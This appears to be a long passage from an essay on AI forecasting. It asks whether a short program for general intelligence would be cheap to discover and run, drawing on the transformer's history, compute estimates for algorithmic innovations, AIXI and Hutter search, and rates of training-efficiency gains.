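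Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that by 27 November volunteers had merged more than 2,000 further changes, but the readable edition was still about 480,000 lines long, and the material that the final theorem depends on had shrunk by only 1.5%. Dehaye, a mathematician who was working on his own shorter version, thinks the effort is stuck at a point where no small edit helps much and only a larger step would. A search that relies on small improvements can fail to find a much shorter program in the same way.

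Mathematicians are also trying to write the argument for human readers. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages and relies on thirteen statements that it does not prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but leaves one estimate unproved. Byrnes may still be right that a hard problem like this has an elegant solution, but nobody has yet written one down in full.

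### What finding it took

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November 2026 and begins with a technique that OpenAI had just announced. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and he steered Claude to the right place to apply them. He credits Claude with dozens of the surprising steps after that.

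The six-week figure leaves out a lot of preparation. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a report in the magazine *Quanta* of months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance. One number theorist told *Quanta* that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Alpöge had not said how much computation the work took, as an anonymous blogger stressed in Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026).

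An earlier attempt shows how much the guidance may have mattered. In August 2026 Claude worked on the hypothesis with almost no mathematical help. By Anthropic's own account, its human supervisor mostly sent messages such as "keep going". Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 other copies of itself to vet its approaches, according to Scientific American. It found a new result about the share of the zeros that mathematicians can prove lie on the line. But the number theorist James Maynard said that none of these approaches offered a path to the hypothesis, since even a share of 100% would leave room for rare exceptions. A search guided by such partial successes could have kept improving without ever reaching a proof.

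The search took six weeks counting from OpenAI's technique, or 167 years counting from Riemann. In October 2026, a mathematician who knew the field and had Claude's help needed little more to find the proof, but hardly anyone knew that. In July, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they still expected it in about 2035. Estimates of when someone will find a simple core of intelligence, including Byrnes's 5 to 25 years, deserve at least as much doubt as those forecasts.

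The proof also counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models will help with such discoveries only the way search engines do. Yudkowsky went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, arguing that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI.

How well this carries over to learning programs depends on how they can be tested. Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct, with little computing. The original proof took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, and the compact one takes an hour or two on an ordinary computer. No such checker exists for a new learning program, so researchers have to train it, and an idea that helps in a small experiment may not help in a large one. AI could still speed up the search a great deal by proposing better ideas, but testing them would take far more computing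 than checking a proof.

### Evolution's search

Natural selection is the only search known to have found general intelligence. Its result is compact, at most 600 million bits by Yudkowsky's figures for the human genome. A blind search for a string of that length would take about 10^180,000,000 tries. Evolution needed far fewer because it built on partial successes, since every one of our ancestors worked well enough to survive and reproduce.

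It was still an immense search. In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment together performed about 10^25 FLOP per second, and that about 10^16 seconds had passed since the first animals with neurons. Multiplying the two gives about 10^41 FLOP, as much computation as 10^15 of the largest training runs of 2025.

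This figure could be wrong by many powers of ten. Nobody knows how many small animals lived in the ancient seas, or how many operations it takes to match a nerve cell. Simple computer models of a nerve cell use a few thousand operations per second, and more realistic ones use over a million. The estimate also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings, which would have to be simulated to re-run evolution on a computer.

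People should be able to search more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution did not select specifically for intelligence, and an experimenter, as Turing noted, would not have to rely on random changes. But the advantage would have to be very large to make the search easy. Even if researchers were a trillion times as efficient as evolution, they would need 10^29 FLOP of experiments by Cotra's estimate, as much as a thousand of the largest training runs of 2025.

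Evolution may also have produced intelligence by luck. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that anyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve must live on a planet where it did. If evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, the people there would see the same history of success that we do, and the 10^41 FLOP would greatly understate the search normally needed.

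## What it took to find the transformer

The transformer is a good test of the discovery claim because it is a short program that turned out to be very general, and its inventors published what they did. If we count only the experiments in the paper that introduced it, finding it took very little computation, since they all ran on a single machine. A broader count, also fair, includes the decades researchers spent developing its parts and the roughly ten thousand times as much computation they then used to learn what it could do.

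### One machine with eight chips

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues set out to improve machine translation. The eight authors, who all did the work at Google, listed themselves in random order and noted what each had done. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time, with attention. Ashish Vaswani and Illia Polosukhin built the first versions, and Noam Shazeer proposed the form of attention they used. The others wrote software and tested, in the paper's words, "countless model variants".

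In a recurrent network, a signal from the first word of a 50-word sentence has to pass through about 50 steps to reach the last word, and no step can start until the previous one has finished. Attention connects any two words in one step and handles all positions at once. Uszkoreit (2017) wrote in *Transformer*, the post announcing the design on Google's research blog, that this suited modern chips, which are good at parallel calculation, and sped up training by up to a factor of ten. Attention also needs less arithmetic when sentences are short. For n tokens and a network of width d, an attention layer takes about n²d operations and a recurrent layer about nd². With 50 tokens and a width of 512, the attention layer takes about 1.3 million operations and the recurrent layer about 13 million.

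The authors trained their models on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics chips (GPUs). Training took 12 hours for the smaller version and 3.5 days for the larger one. On a standard English–German test, the larger version scored 28.4 on BLEU, a scale of up to 100 for how closely a translation matches human ones. The previous best was 26.4, from a combination of several networks. Even the smaller version beat that, using 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP of training compute compared with the combination's 7.7 × 10^19. The English–French result was less clear, because the paper gives it as 41.8 in one place and 41.0 in another, and the best earlier combination had scored 41.3.

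Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculated that training every model in the transformer paper, including the variants, took a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP. The largest training runs of 2025 used over two million times as much. Most of the 20 or so models took about 12 hours each to train, so one machine could have done all the reported training in about two and a half weeks.

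The computing time needed soon fell further. By June 2018, Ott, Edunov and colleagues had matched the English–German result in under five hours on eight GPUs by storing numbers less precisely and processing more text before each update (*Scaling Neural Machine Translation*, 2018).

The paper reports only about 18 of its countless variants, so the real amount of computation was higher than Barnett counted. But even a hundred times that count would be 4 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of what Byrnes's figures imply for training one brain-like AI.

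### Where the parts came from

The authors of the 2017 paper didn't invent most of what they used.

| Date | Step | Purpose or result |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Backpropagation | Analysing rounding errors |
| 2007 | Nvidia's CUDA software | Running general programs on GPUs |
| September 2014 | Attention | Translation |
| December 2014 | Adam | Training neural networks of many kinds |
| August 2015 | Subword tokens | Translating rare words |
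| December 2015 | Residual connections | Recognising images |
| July 2016 | Layer normalisation | Training networks faster, including recurrent ones |
| June 2017 | Transformer | Translation |
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | One network, trained on general text, adapts to many language tasks |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | A larger network does some tasks without being adapted |
| January 2020 | First scaling laws | Formulas for how loss falls with size, data and computation |
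| May 2020 | GPT-3 | A much larger network learns tasks from examples in its input |
| March 2022 | Correction to the scaling laws | A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of data |

Backpropagation is by far the oldest part. Seppo Linnainmaa published it in 1970 without mentioning neural networks, according to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013). *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) recounts that others reinvented it several times before it became famous in 1986. The most important part of the program was therefore in print for 16 years while most of the people who could have used it didn't know about it.

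The other ideas came in quick succession. Earlier translation networks had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this was a bottleneck. Their paper, *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, let the network draw on the relevant words of the original as it produced each word of the translation. Three months later, *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) introduced the optimiser that the 2017 paper used. Subword tokens, which split rare words into common pieces, followed in 2015.

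Residual connections, which microgpt uses, add each step's output to its input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used them to train image networks of up to 152 layers, eight times as many as a well-known earlier design. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced a way to keep the numbers inside a network at a steady scale using only one training example at a time. An older method needed a whole batch of examples and was hard to apply to recurrent networks.

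In February 2017, *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, a history of the field, said that layer normalisation had not become as influential as batch normalisation. Four months later, the transformer used layer normalisation after every attention step and every feed-forward network. Even experts can have trouble telling which parts of their field will matter.

Uszkoreit already had some evidence that attention could work alone, because he had co-authored a 2016 paper that used it without a recurrent network. The 2017 paper names that work as a rare exception. The transformer therefore had a short description for someone who already knew the literature of mid-2016, and it came only 11 months after layer normalisation. This is good evidence that people can combine known parts quickly, but it is little evidence of how long the parts themselves take to find.

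### A costly search next door

Google had also funded many experiments on the older designs. For *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) used more than 250,000 GPU hours on several hundred runs, with the same English–German task. The runs in the transformer paper would total somewhat over 3,000 GPU hours.

One result of that exploration bears directly on a symbol in the transformer's formula for attention:

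Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is here the length of each key, and softmax converts scores into weights. Vaswani and colleagues cited a finding by Britz and colleagues that multiplying queries by keys works worse than a slower alternative when the keys are long, and suspected that the products grew too large. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their product has variance d. Very large scores push nearly all the weight onto one token, and the slopes that training relies on almost vanish. Dividing by √d, which is 8 for keys of length 64, brings the variance back to 1.

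The division adds a few characters to the program. "Attention Is All You Need" could introduce it without repeating the 250,000 hours, because its authors' colleagues had already published the result. Not all of those hours should count toward finding the transformer, since most went to testing settings for recurrent networks that the transformer made obsolete. But any count that starts in 2017 includes none of them.

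Slow hardware had also held the search back. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that the time and computation needed to train neural translation systems slowed down experiments and innovation. The transformer trained faster, which eased this problem for its successors, but it also depended on faster chips. The 2017 paper estimated that a P100 chip sustained 9.5 trillion operations a second, over three times as many as the older K80.

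### Finding out what it could do

"Attention Is All You Need" showed that the transformer translated well. It also reported a test on one other task, working out the grammatical structure of English sentences, in which the transformer beat all but one of the earlier systems with little adjustment. The paper described plans to try images, sound and video. Nothing in its results showed that the same design, made thousands of times larger, would write programs or answer questions about law.

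OpenAI did much of the work that showed this. According to figures from Karpathy, the company trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000, an amount a small group could have afforded. GPT-3 took more than 7,000 times as much computation as all the experiments in the 2017 paper.

Finding the scaling laws took further work. A developer with a fixed amount of computation has to choose between a larger network and more text. OpenAI's 2020 formula implied that with ten times the computation, the network should have 5.4 times as many weights and train on 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind's researchers found that both should grow by roughly the same factor, about 3.2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes OpenAI's error to small test models, an incomplete count of their weights and a fixed warm-up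 period at the start of training.

Correcting the error changes a few numbers in the settings and doesn't lengthen the program. Yet Barnett estimates that the experiments behind the correction took about 10^23 FLOP, over 2,000 times as much as those for the transformer itself. By a formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive, the correction cuts the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, but by about 11 at GPT-3's scale. This may be why nobody noticed the error sooner.

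Byrnes gives a similar explanation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks that the correction made little difference until training runs were huge, that researchers found it fairly soon after that, and that testing for it was very expensive.

### What 36 innovations cost

The transformer might have taken unusually little computation to find. To check, Barnett catalogued 36 innovations that went into training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated how much computation the experiments in its original paper used and how fast the hardware was.

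Nine innovations took a negligible amount of arithmetic, mostly because they only reorganise calculations without changing the answers. Some of these still needed large machines for testing, and one method of dividing the work needed hardware as fast as nearly 500 H100s. The largest estimate, for a paper on training networks to predict several tokens at once, is 3.85 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than it took to train GPT-3.

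With the negligible cases excluded, the computation per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% range 1.9 to 3.4). Computing speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips cannot explain the growth. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would use about 10^24 FLOP.

Barnett also asked how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible with limited compute. A cap at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half, and so would a limit of eight H100s. The second figure is rough because his table gives no hardware speed for 13 of the innovations, though 14 of the other 23 fit within the limit. By his figures, the transformer's eight P100s together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

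This is the best available evidence for the discovery claim. It means that a small laboratory, or a patient individual with a lot of money, had enough hardware to find about half of these improvements. But Barnett counts only successful, published experiments. He leaves out failed trials, the earlier research behind each innovation, and later tests of whether it still helped at larger scale. He also leaves out secret improvements at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and everything after pretraining.

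His figures are therefore a lower bound on what researchers spent, but they could have succeeded with less, since people with less computing power would have run smaller tests and stopped the bad ones earlier. A smaller test can replace a larger one only to the extent that an idea looks equally good at both sizes.

### An advantage that grows with computation

A scale-dependent improvement reduces the computation needed for training by a larger factor when the training run is larger. Suppose training an old design takes C operations, and a new design reaches the same loss with C / f(C). If f is always 2, a single small training run is enough to reveal the improvement, but if f rises from 2 to 1,000 as C grows, a small run greatly understates it.

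Gundlach and colleagues suspected that such improvements explained a mismatch between an earlier estimate of algorithmic progress and their own experiments. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, had used published results to estimate a rate of progress, which implied that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach and colleagues tested well-known changes one at a time on a small transformer, most improved efficiency by less than a factor of two.

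They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks before 2017, at a range of small sizes. The transformers had 1.6 to 29 million weights and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. Both learned from the same web text, and the researchers tuned the size of the training steps separately for each design. The results closely followed two formulas, where C is training compute in FLOP:

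transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that would remain for any model, because text is not perfectly predictable. The transformer's larger exponent means its loss falls faster as computation grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss of 4.4. By these formulas, the ratio nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. They expect it to be about 77 at the scale of training runs in 2017.

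The researchers also built a transformer without four of the main changes made since 2017, and its loss fell at almost the same rate as a modern transformer's as compute increased. Most later refinements therefore seem to reduce the compute needed by a fixed factor at any scale.

When extended to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical large budget in 2023, the formulas give a total compute saving of about 3,360 times compared with an LSTM. Switching to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the correction to the scaling laws for 3.7, and the remaining changes for about 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the researchers compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer and the scaling-law correction, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

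These figures are extrapolated far beyond the experiments. The largest transformer tested took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, and the 2023 budget is tens of thousands of times larger. When the researchers changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also warn that better settings might narrow the gap, since there is little research on how to scale LSTMs.

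Ho and colleagues had estimated a smaller advantage for the transformer, with a median of 7.2 and a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7. They also saw no clear slowdown in progress after it appeared. Gundlach and colleagues can explain that without many further discoveries, because the transformer's advantage kept growing as developers bought more computers. Their experiments are strong, direct evidence of a widening gap at small sizes, but the 88% depends on the gap continuing to widen in the same way at larger sizes.

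The experiments also suggest that not every part listed in the transformer's history was essential. Choosing Adam over a simpler optimiser, or one kind of normalisation over another, saved less than a factor of two, although such choices can make training more reliable. Without Adam, researchers might still have found the transformer at about the same time.

### The right program on a small computer

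The two formulas give some support to Carmack's suspicion that slow machines kept researchers from seeing the value of good ideas in the 1970s and 1980s. If the formulas also held at very small scales, the curves would cross at roughly 10^13 FLOP. Below that the LSTM would do better, and a researcher who had written a transformer would see no reason to keep it. A one-megahertz computer performing one operation per cycle would take about four months to perform 10^13 operations. The crossing point is little more than a guess, because a small change in either exponent moves it a long way.

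A hobbyist today has a much better chance of finding the transformer. The 7.9-fold gap between the two designs appears at about 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP, which one H100 can perform in seconds. Gundlach and colleagues ran all of their final experiments in three days on eight GPUs. Anyone who carefully compared the two designs now would prefer the transformer.

The comparison has to be careful, though, because one badly chosen setting could hide a major discovery. Dropout is a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise its data. In one of their small tests, an LSTM reached a loss of 6.5 with the recommended dropout and 5.9 without it. By the LSTM's formula, it would take about eight times as much computation to lower the loss by that much, which is roughly the transformer's whole advantage at the smallest scale.

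More computation makes such mistakes matter less. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, imagines a world that had not found the transformer by 2026. A very poor version built then might be only 100 times better than an LSTM instead of 1,000 times, but everyone would still notice. On this view, more computation makes the right program easier to recognise, and it would have been very hard to delay the transformer's discovery for long.

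The same reasoning makes a search on small machines look less promising. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some programs might do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A small group that found one would have to spend a lot of money on a program that had done worse than existing ones in its own tests.

Byrnes draws a more optimistic conclusion from the same experiments. In his 2026 essay he estimates that, apart from the transformer and the corrected scaling laws, changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten. He takes this as modest evidence that once researchers have the main idea, they soon get close to the best it can do, which would fit his expectation that a new kind of AI would need little further work. He stresses that he isn't an expert on training language models and that the comparison isn't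 strong evidence either way.

The record supports Byrnes's claim that only a small number of big ideas were needed. It doesn't show that such ideas are easy to recognise, since the largest gains appeared only when developers spent much more on computation. Byrnes replies that the AI he expects will need so little computation that researchers can test it at full scale repeatedly. If he is right, the transformer's history is a poor guide to how long the search will take, but his argument for a quick search then depends on his guess that the program will need little computation.

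## Whether a short program is cheap to run

Byrnes's guess that AGI would run on one graphics card supports both his hardware figure and his expectation of a quick search, so it needs good evidence of its own. The program's shortness can't provide that evidence, because the shortest complete specifications of general intelligence that anyone has written down also need the most computation, and no computer could finish running them.

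### General intelligence in one line

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is a method for predicting any sequence of bits. It considers every program that could have produced the bits so far and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), which is also its share of the computer's time in Levin search. The weight of a sequence x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(q)) over all programs q whose output begins with x.

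The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the weight of x followed by a 1, divided by M(x), the weight of x. If a program generated the sequence, the predictions converge on the right answers.

No computer can calculate these weights exactly, because there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing so far will print x later or run forever. Stopping the calculation early gives approximate weights, but Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* why this gives up the method's main attraction. Any computable rule for when to stop turns the method into an ordinary computable predictor, and for every such predictor there is a sequence, like the one in Legg's proof, that always contradicts its predictions.

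The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. He called the result AIXI, and Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The agent acts in turns, up to a last turn m. After each action a, it receives an observation and a reward r. The final sum adds up the weights of all programs q that fit both the agent's experience so far and one possible future. Each Σ before it sums over the observations and rewards the agent might receive next, and each max picks the best action. AIXI thus searches a tree of possible futures, much as Shannon's method searches a tree of chess moves, but it also has to learn the rules of the game by dropping programs that its experience contradicts. Hutter calls AIXI more a definition than an algorithm, because a computer can only approach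 its choices in the limit.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, also describes a bounded version, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers every program of up to l bits that could choose the agent's actions and allows each one t steps per turn. It then follows the program that can prove the highest expected reward. The time per turn is of order

t × 2^l.

Hutter's AIXItl considers programs up to l bits long and runs each for up to t steps per action. If l is 100, which is about a dozen characters of code, and t is 1,000, a single action takes about 10^33 steps. That is as many operations as ten million of the largest training runs of 2025. Hutter wrote that a direct implementation would be possible at best in toy environments.

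Programmers have built approximations of AIXI that need less computation by giving up generality. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, considers a restricted family of models of its surroundings and samples some possible futures instead of searching them all. It learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes from such approximations that intelligence by this measure can rise continuously with more computation and data, though it says the algorithms are still impractical.

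Hutter thinks intelligence can be condensed into a few formulas, contrary to common belief. But he grants that programmers who want to reduce the computation should build in special-purpose methods from the start. On his account, a program for intelligence that is practical to run would probably be longer than one that needs too much computation.

### Short and fast at once

A theorem Hutter proved in 2002 seems at first to contradict this. Suppose someone has a slow but correct program for a well-defined problem. Hutter's algorithm, M, spends a tenth of its time searching all possible proofs for ones showing that some other program always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a stated time limit. It spends another tenth calculating those limits for the given input. It spends the remaining 80% running whichever program currently has the lowest limit, for 1 step, then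 2, 4, 8 and so on.

For every program p that has such a proof, and every input x,

M's time ≤ 5 × t(x) + d × (time to calculate t(x)) + c,

where t(x) is p's proven limit. The constants d and c depend on p but not on x:

d = 40 × 2^(length of p + length of the program for t)

c = 40 × 2^(length of the proof + 1) × a term that grows with the square of the proof's length.

If a user gave M only the school method for multiplying matrices, M would take at most about five times as long as Strassen's method on large enough matrices.

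Hutter also showed that the fastest program is among the shortest, so in theory nobody has to write a long program to get a fast one. Adding M's fixed machinery to the shortest provably correct program makes it only slightly longer, and for large enough inputs the result takes at most about five times as long as the fastest provable program.

In practice, inputs are never large enough to make the constant c negligible. Even a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters, makes c more than 10^302 steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants tremendous. He asks whether searching for the program that is fastest on sufficiently large inputs typically produces programs that are slow at practical sizes, and says that the known examples seem to support this. The theorem also needs a formal specification of the problem, and he writes that it does not help with poorly specified ones.

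A short program can always search for a fast method while it runs, but the search adds to its running time. Engineers who write fast routines for PyTorch do that work beforehand, which takes extra code and working hours.

Charles Bennett calls an object logically deep if it has a short description but takes a long time to produce. Bennett (1994), in *Complexity in the Universe*, defines an object as t-deep with b bits of confidence if programs that finish within t steps make up less than 2^(−b) of the total weight of all programs that produce it. A string of zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A string of coin tosses is shallow too, because a program can do little better than copy it out. The second million digits of π may be deep, since Bennett knew of no small program that produces them quickly, but nobody had proved it. He also showed that no fast process can turn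 a shallow object into a deep one, apart from small allowances. In an earlier passage that *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) quotes, Bennett said that a message's value lies in its "buried redundancy", which a receiver could work out unaided but only with considerable effort. A short learning program could produce either a shallow model or a deep one, so the claim that AGI would take little compute to train is a further claim that a generally intelligent model is shallow for someone who already has the data.

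### What it costs to train and use a transformer

For the transformer, we can simply count the arithmetic. The network uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition for every token. Backpropagation takes about twice as much arithmetic again, because it works out slopes for both the weights and the intermediate results. This gives engineers' usual rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

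The rule leaves out the comparison of queries with keys, which is a small part of the total computation unless the texts are very long. The rule doesn't depend on the length of the program.

GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) ≈ 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

This agrees with OpenAI's own figure.

Some newer models send each token through only some of their weights, and only those weights add to the arithmetic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Chinese model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, which reduces the arithmetic by a factor of about 33. Even so, training it takes 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, nearly as much as all of GPT-3's training, and developers of large open models have trained on 15 trillion tokens or more.

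Training GPT-3 at the speed of microgpt's plain Python would take more than three billion years. The program's 1,000 training cycles process about 7,000 tokens with 4,192 weights, which takes 1.8 × 10^8 floating-point operations. A laptop does this in about a minute, at a rate of about 3 million operations a second. The laptop would also run out of memory on the first token, because microgpt keeps every intermediate result for backpropagation, and a network of GPT-3's size produces about 350 billion of them per token. At 100 bytes each, the results for one token would take up 35 terabytes.

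An H100 chip working at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, over a hundred million times as many as microgpt performs on a laptop. This whole difference falls under what Karpathy calls "just efficiency". A thousand of these chips could do GPT-3's training in nine days.

The largest training runs use much more computation than GPT-3's did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this computation has grown about fivefold a year, and notes that this trend would make the runs some 3,000 times larger by 2030. Starting from about 10^26 FLOP in 2025, they would have reached about 5 × 10^26 in 2026. If an H100 costs $3 an hour and works at 40% of its peak speed, 10^26 FLOP costs about $200 million and 5 × 10^26 about $1 billion. These figures are extrapolations, since the leading companies rarely publish their own. They cover only the final run, and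 companies with newer chips may pay less.

Running a trained model takes about two operations per active weight for each token, fewer than training because there is no backpropagation. The large DeepSeek model needs about 10^11 operations per token. Generating ten tokens a second, faster than people speak, would use about a thousandth of one H100's computing capacity. Memory is a bigger obstacle. Even at 4 bits per weight, the model's 1.6 trillion weights take up 800 gigabytes, the memory of ten H100s. A company can share those chips among many users, but someone who wants to run a single copy needs all ten.

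### GPT-2 for $73

The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly, and this is the best evidence that training could become cheap. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. By early 2026, Karpathy's nanochat could match it on CORE, a set of tests of reasoning and knowledge, after three hours of training on eight H100s, which cost about $73. When nanochat came out in October 2025, it needed 12 hours of training to do slightly better than GPT-2, according to the software developer Simon Willison. At $24 an hour, that cost nearly $300.

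Between 2019 and 2026 the cost fell by a factor of about 600. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests a possible breakdown:

6 × 5 × 2.5 × 8 = 600.

He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to code that makes better use of the hardware, and 8 to better data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, whereas nanochat learns from carefully selected educational pages, which should help on tests of knowledge. Byrnes says he did not check the breakdown in detail. If it is roughly right, changes to the program, including those that only make it faster, account for a factor of 12.5, and cheaper hardware and better data account for the remaining factor of 48.

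GPT-2 is also very weak by current standards. nanochat shows that people can repeat an old achievement cheaply once they know how, but the best models have become more expensive. If the computation used to train the largest models grew fivefold a year, it would have increased nearly 80,000-fold over the same seven years.

### How fast training gets cheaper

Byrnes estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the corrected scaling laws, have improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. He attributes a factor of 2 or 3 to sending each token through only part of the network. In his reading, five other well-known changes together contributed a factor of less than 1.5, and he allows another factor of 2 for tricks that the experiments left out.

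Gundlach and colleagues also found that savings overlap, which is another reason to expect a low total. The individual savings they measured multiply to a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, but a network that combined all the changes saved only a factor of 7.9.

Other researchers report much faster progress, but they measure different things. Ho and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to predict text equally well falls about threefold a year. Their method counts everything except computation, including better data, as algorithmic progress.

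*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures the ability of AI models on a range of tests and separates the effect of better methods from that of more computation. It first estimates how much extra computation helps within one family of similar models. If it helps only a little, better methods and data must explain more of the improvement over time. Using Meta's LLaMA models as the reference family, the paper estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls about fivefold a year, with a 95% range of 2 to 10. The estimate excludes distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. It also assumes that the rate is the same at every scale, because the data were too sparse to test this.

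MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, published the highest figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on a combined index of test scores, the analysis fits a line over time through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. The analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training.

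A February 2026 essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI reviews these estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. The table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. Its last column gives the time until an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take only 2 × 10^22, the amount that Byrnes's figures imply for a brain-like AI.

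| Estimate | What it measures | Saving per year | Years until 2 × 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 | 1.3× | 32 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for equally good text prediction | 3× | 8 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Compute for equal test scores, without distilled models | 5× | 5 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all of training | 10× | 4 |
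| MIRI, median | Least compute yet for a given test score | 16× | 3 |
| MIRI, weighted average | The same | 60× | 2 |

The higher rates are a poor guide to how much better the learning program is getting. The Epoch AI essay notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold reduction in training compute each year would imply a nearly million-fold reduction between two fairly similar algorithms. It suggests that much of the measured progress came from better data, and much of the rest from using more computation with a few scale-dependent improvements. The trend lines also depend on very few models. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million, per year.

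Distillation makes some models look cheaper to train than they were. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability for 3% of its training compute, but that 3% doesn't include the compute used to train the larger model. A company that wants to go beyond the best existing model can't save money this way, because there is no better model to copy.

Some of the disagreement may come from counting the same progress twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes imagines a company whose chips run at 60% of their peak speed. When it buys more chips, the figure falls to 40% until its engineers restore it. The engineers could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency, but anyone who assumes the extra chips run at 60% has already counted it.

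Byrnes's low estimate seems the best supported for the learning program itself, because controlled experiments back most of it. But if, as he believes, people soon get close to the best a given method can do, better engineering will not make the transformer thousands of times cheaper to train. His prediction therefore depends on a different learning algorithm that would not rely on training data as language models do. The transformer's record provides little evidence about what that algorithm would cost.

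### What the brain shows

The human brain is the strongest evidence that general intelligence can be cheap to run, because it is a working example. It runs on about 20 watts. Over 30 years, it uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, which would cost several hundred dollars at household electricity prices. By comparison, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on H100s would use about 350 million kilowatt-hours if each chip and its cooling drew one kilowatt.

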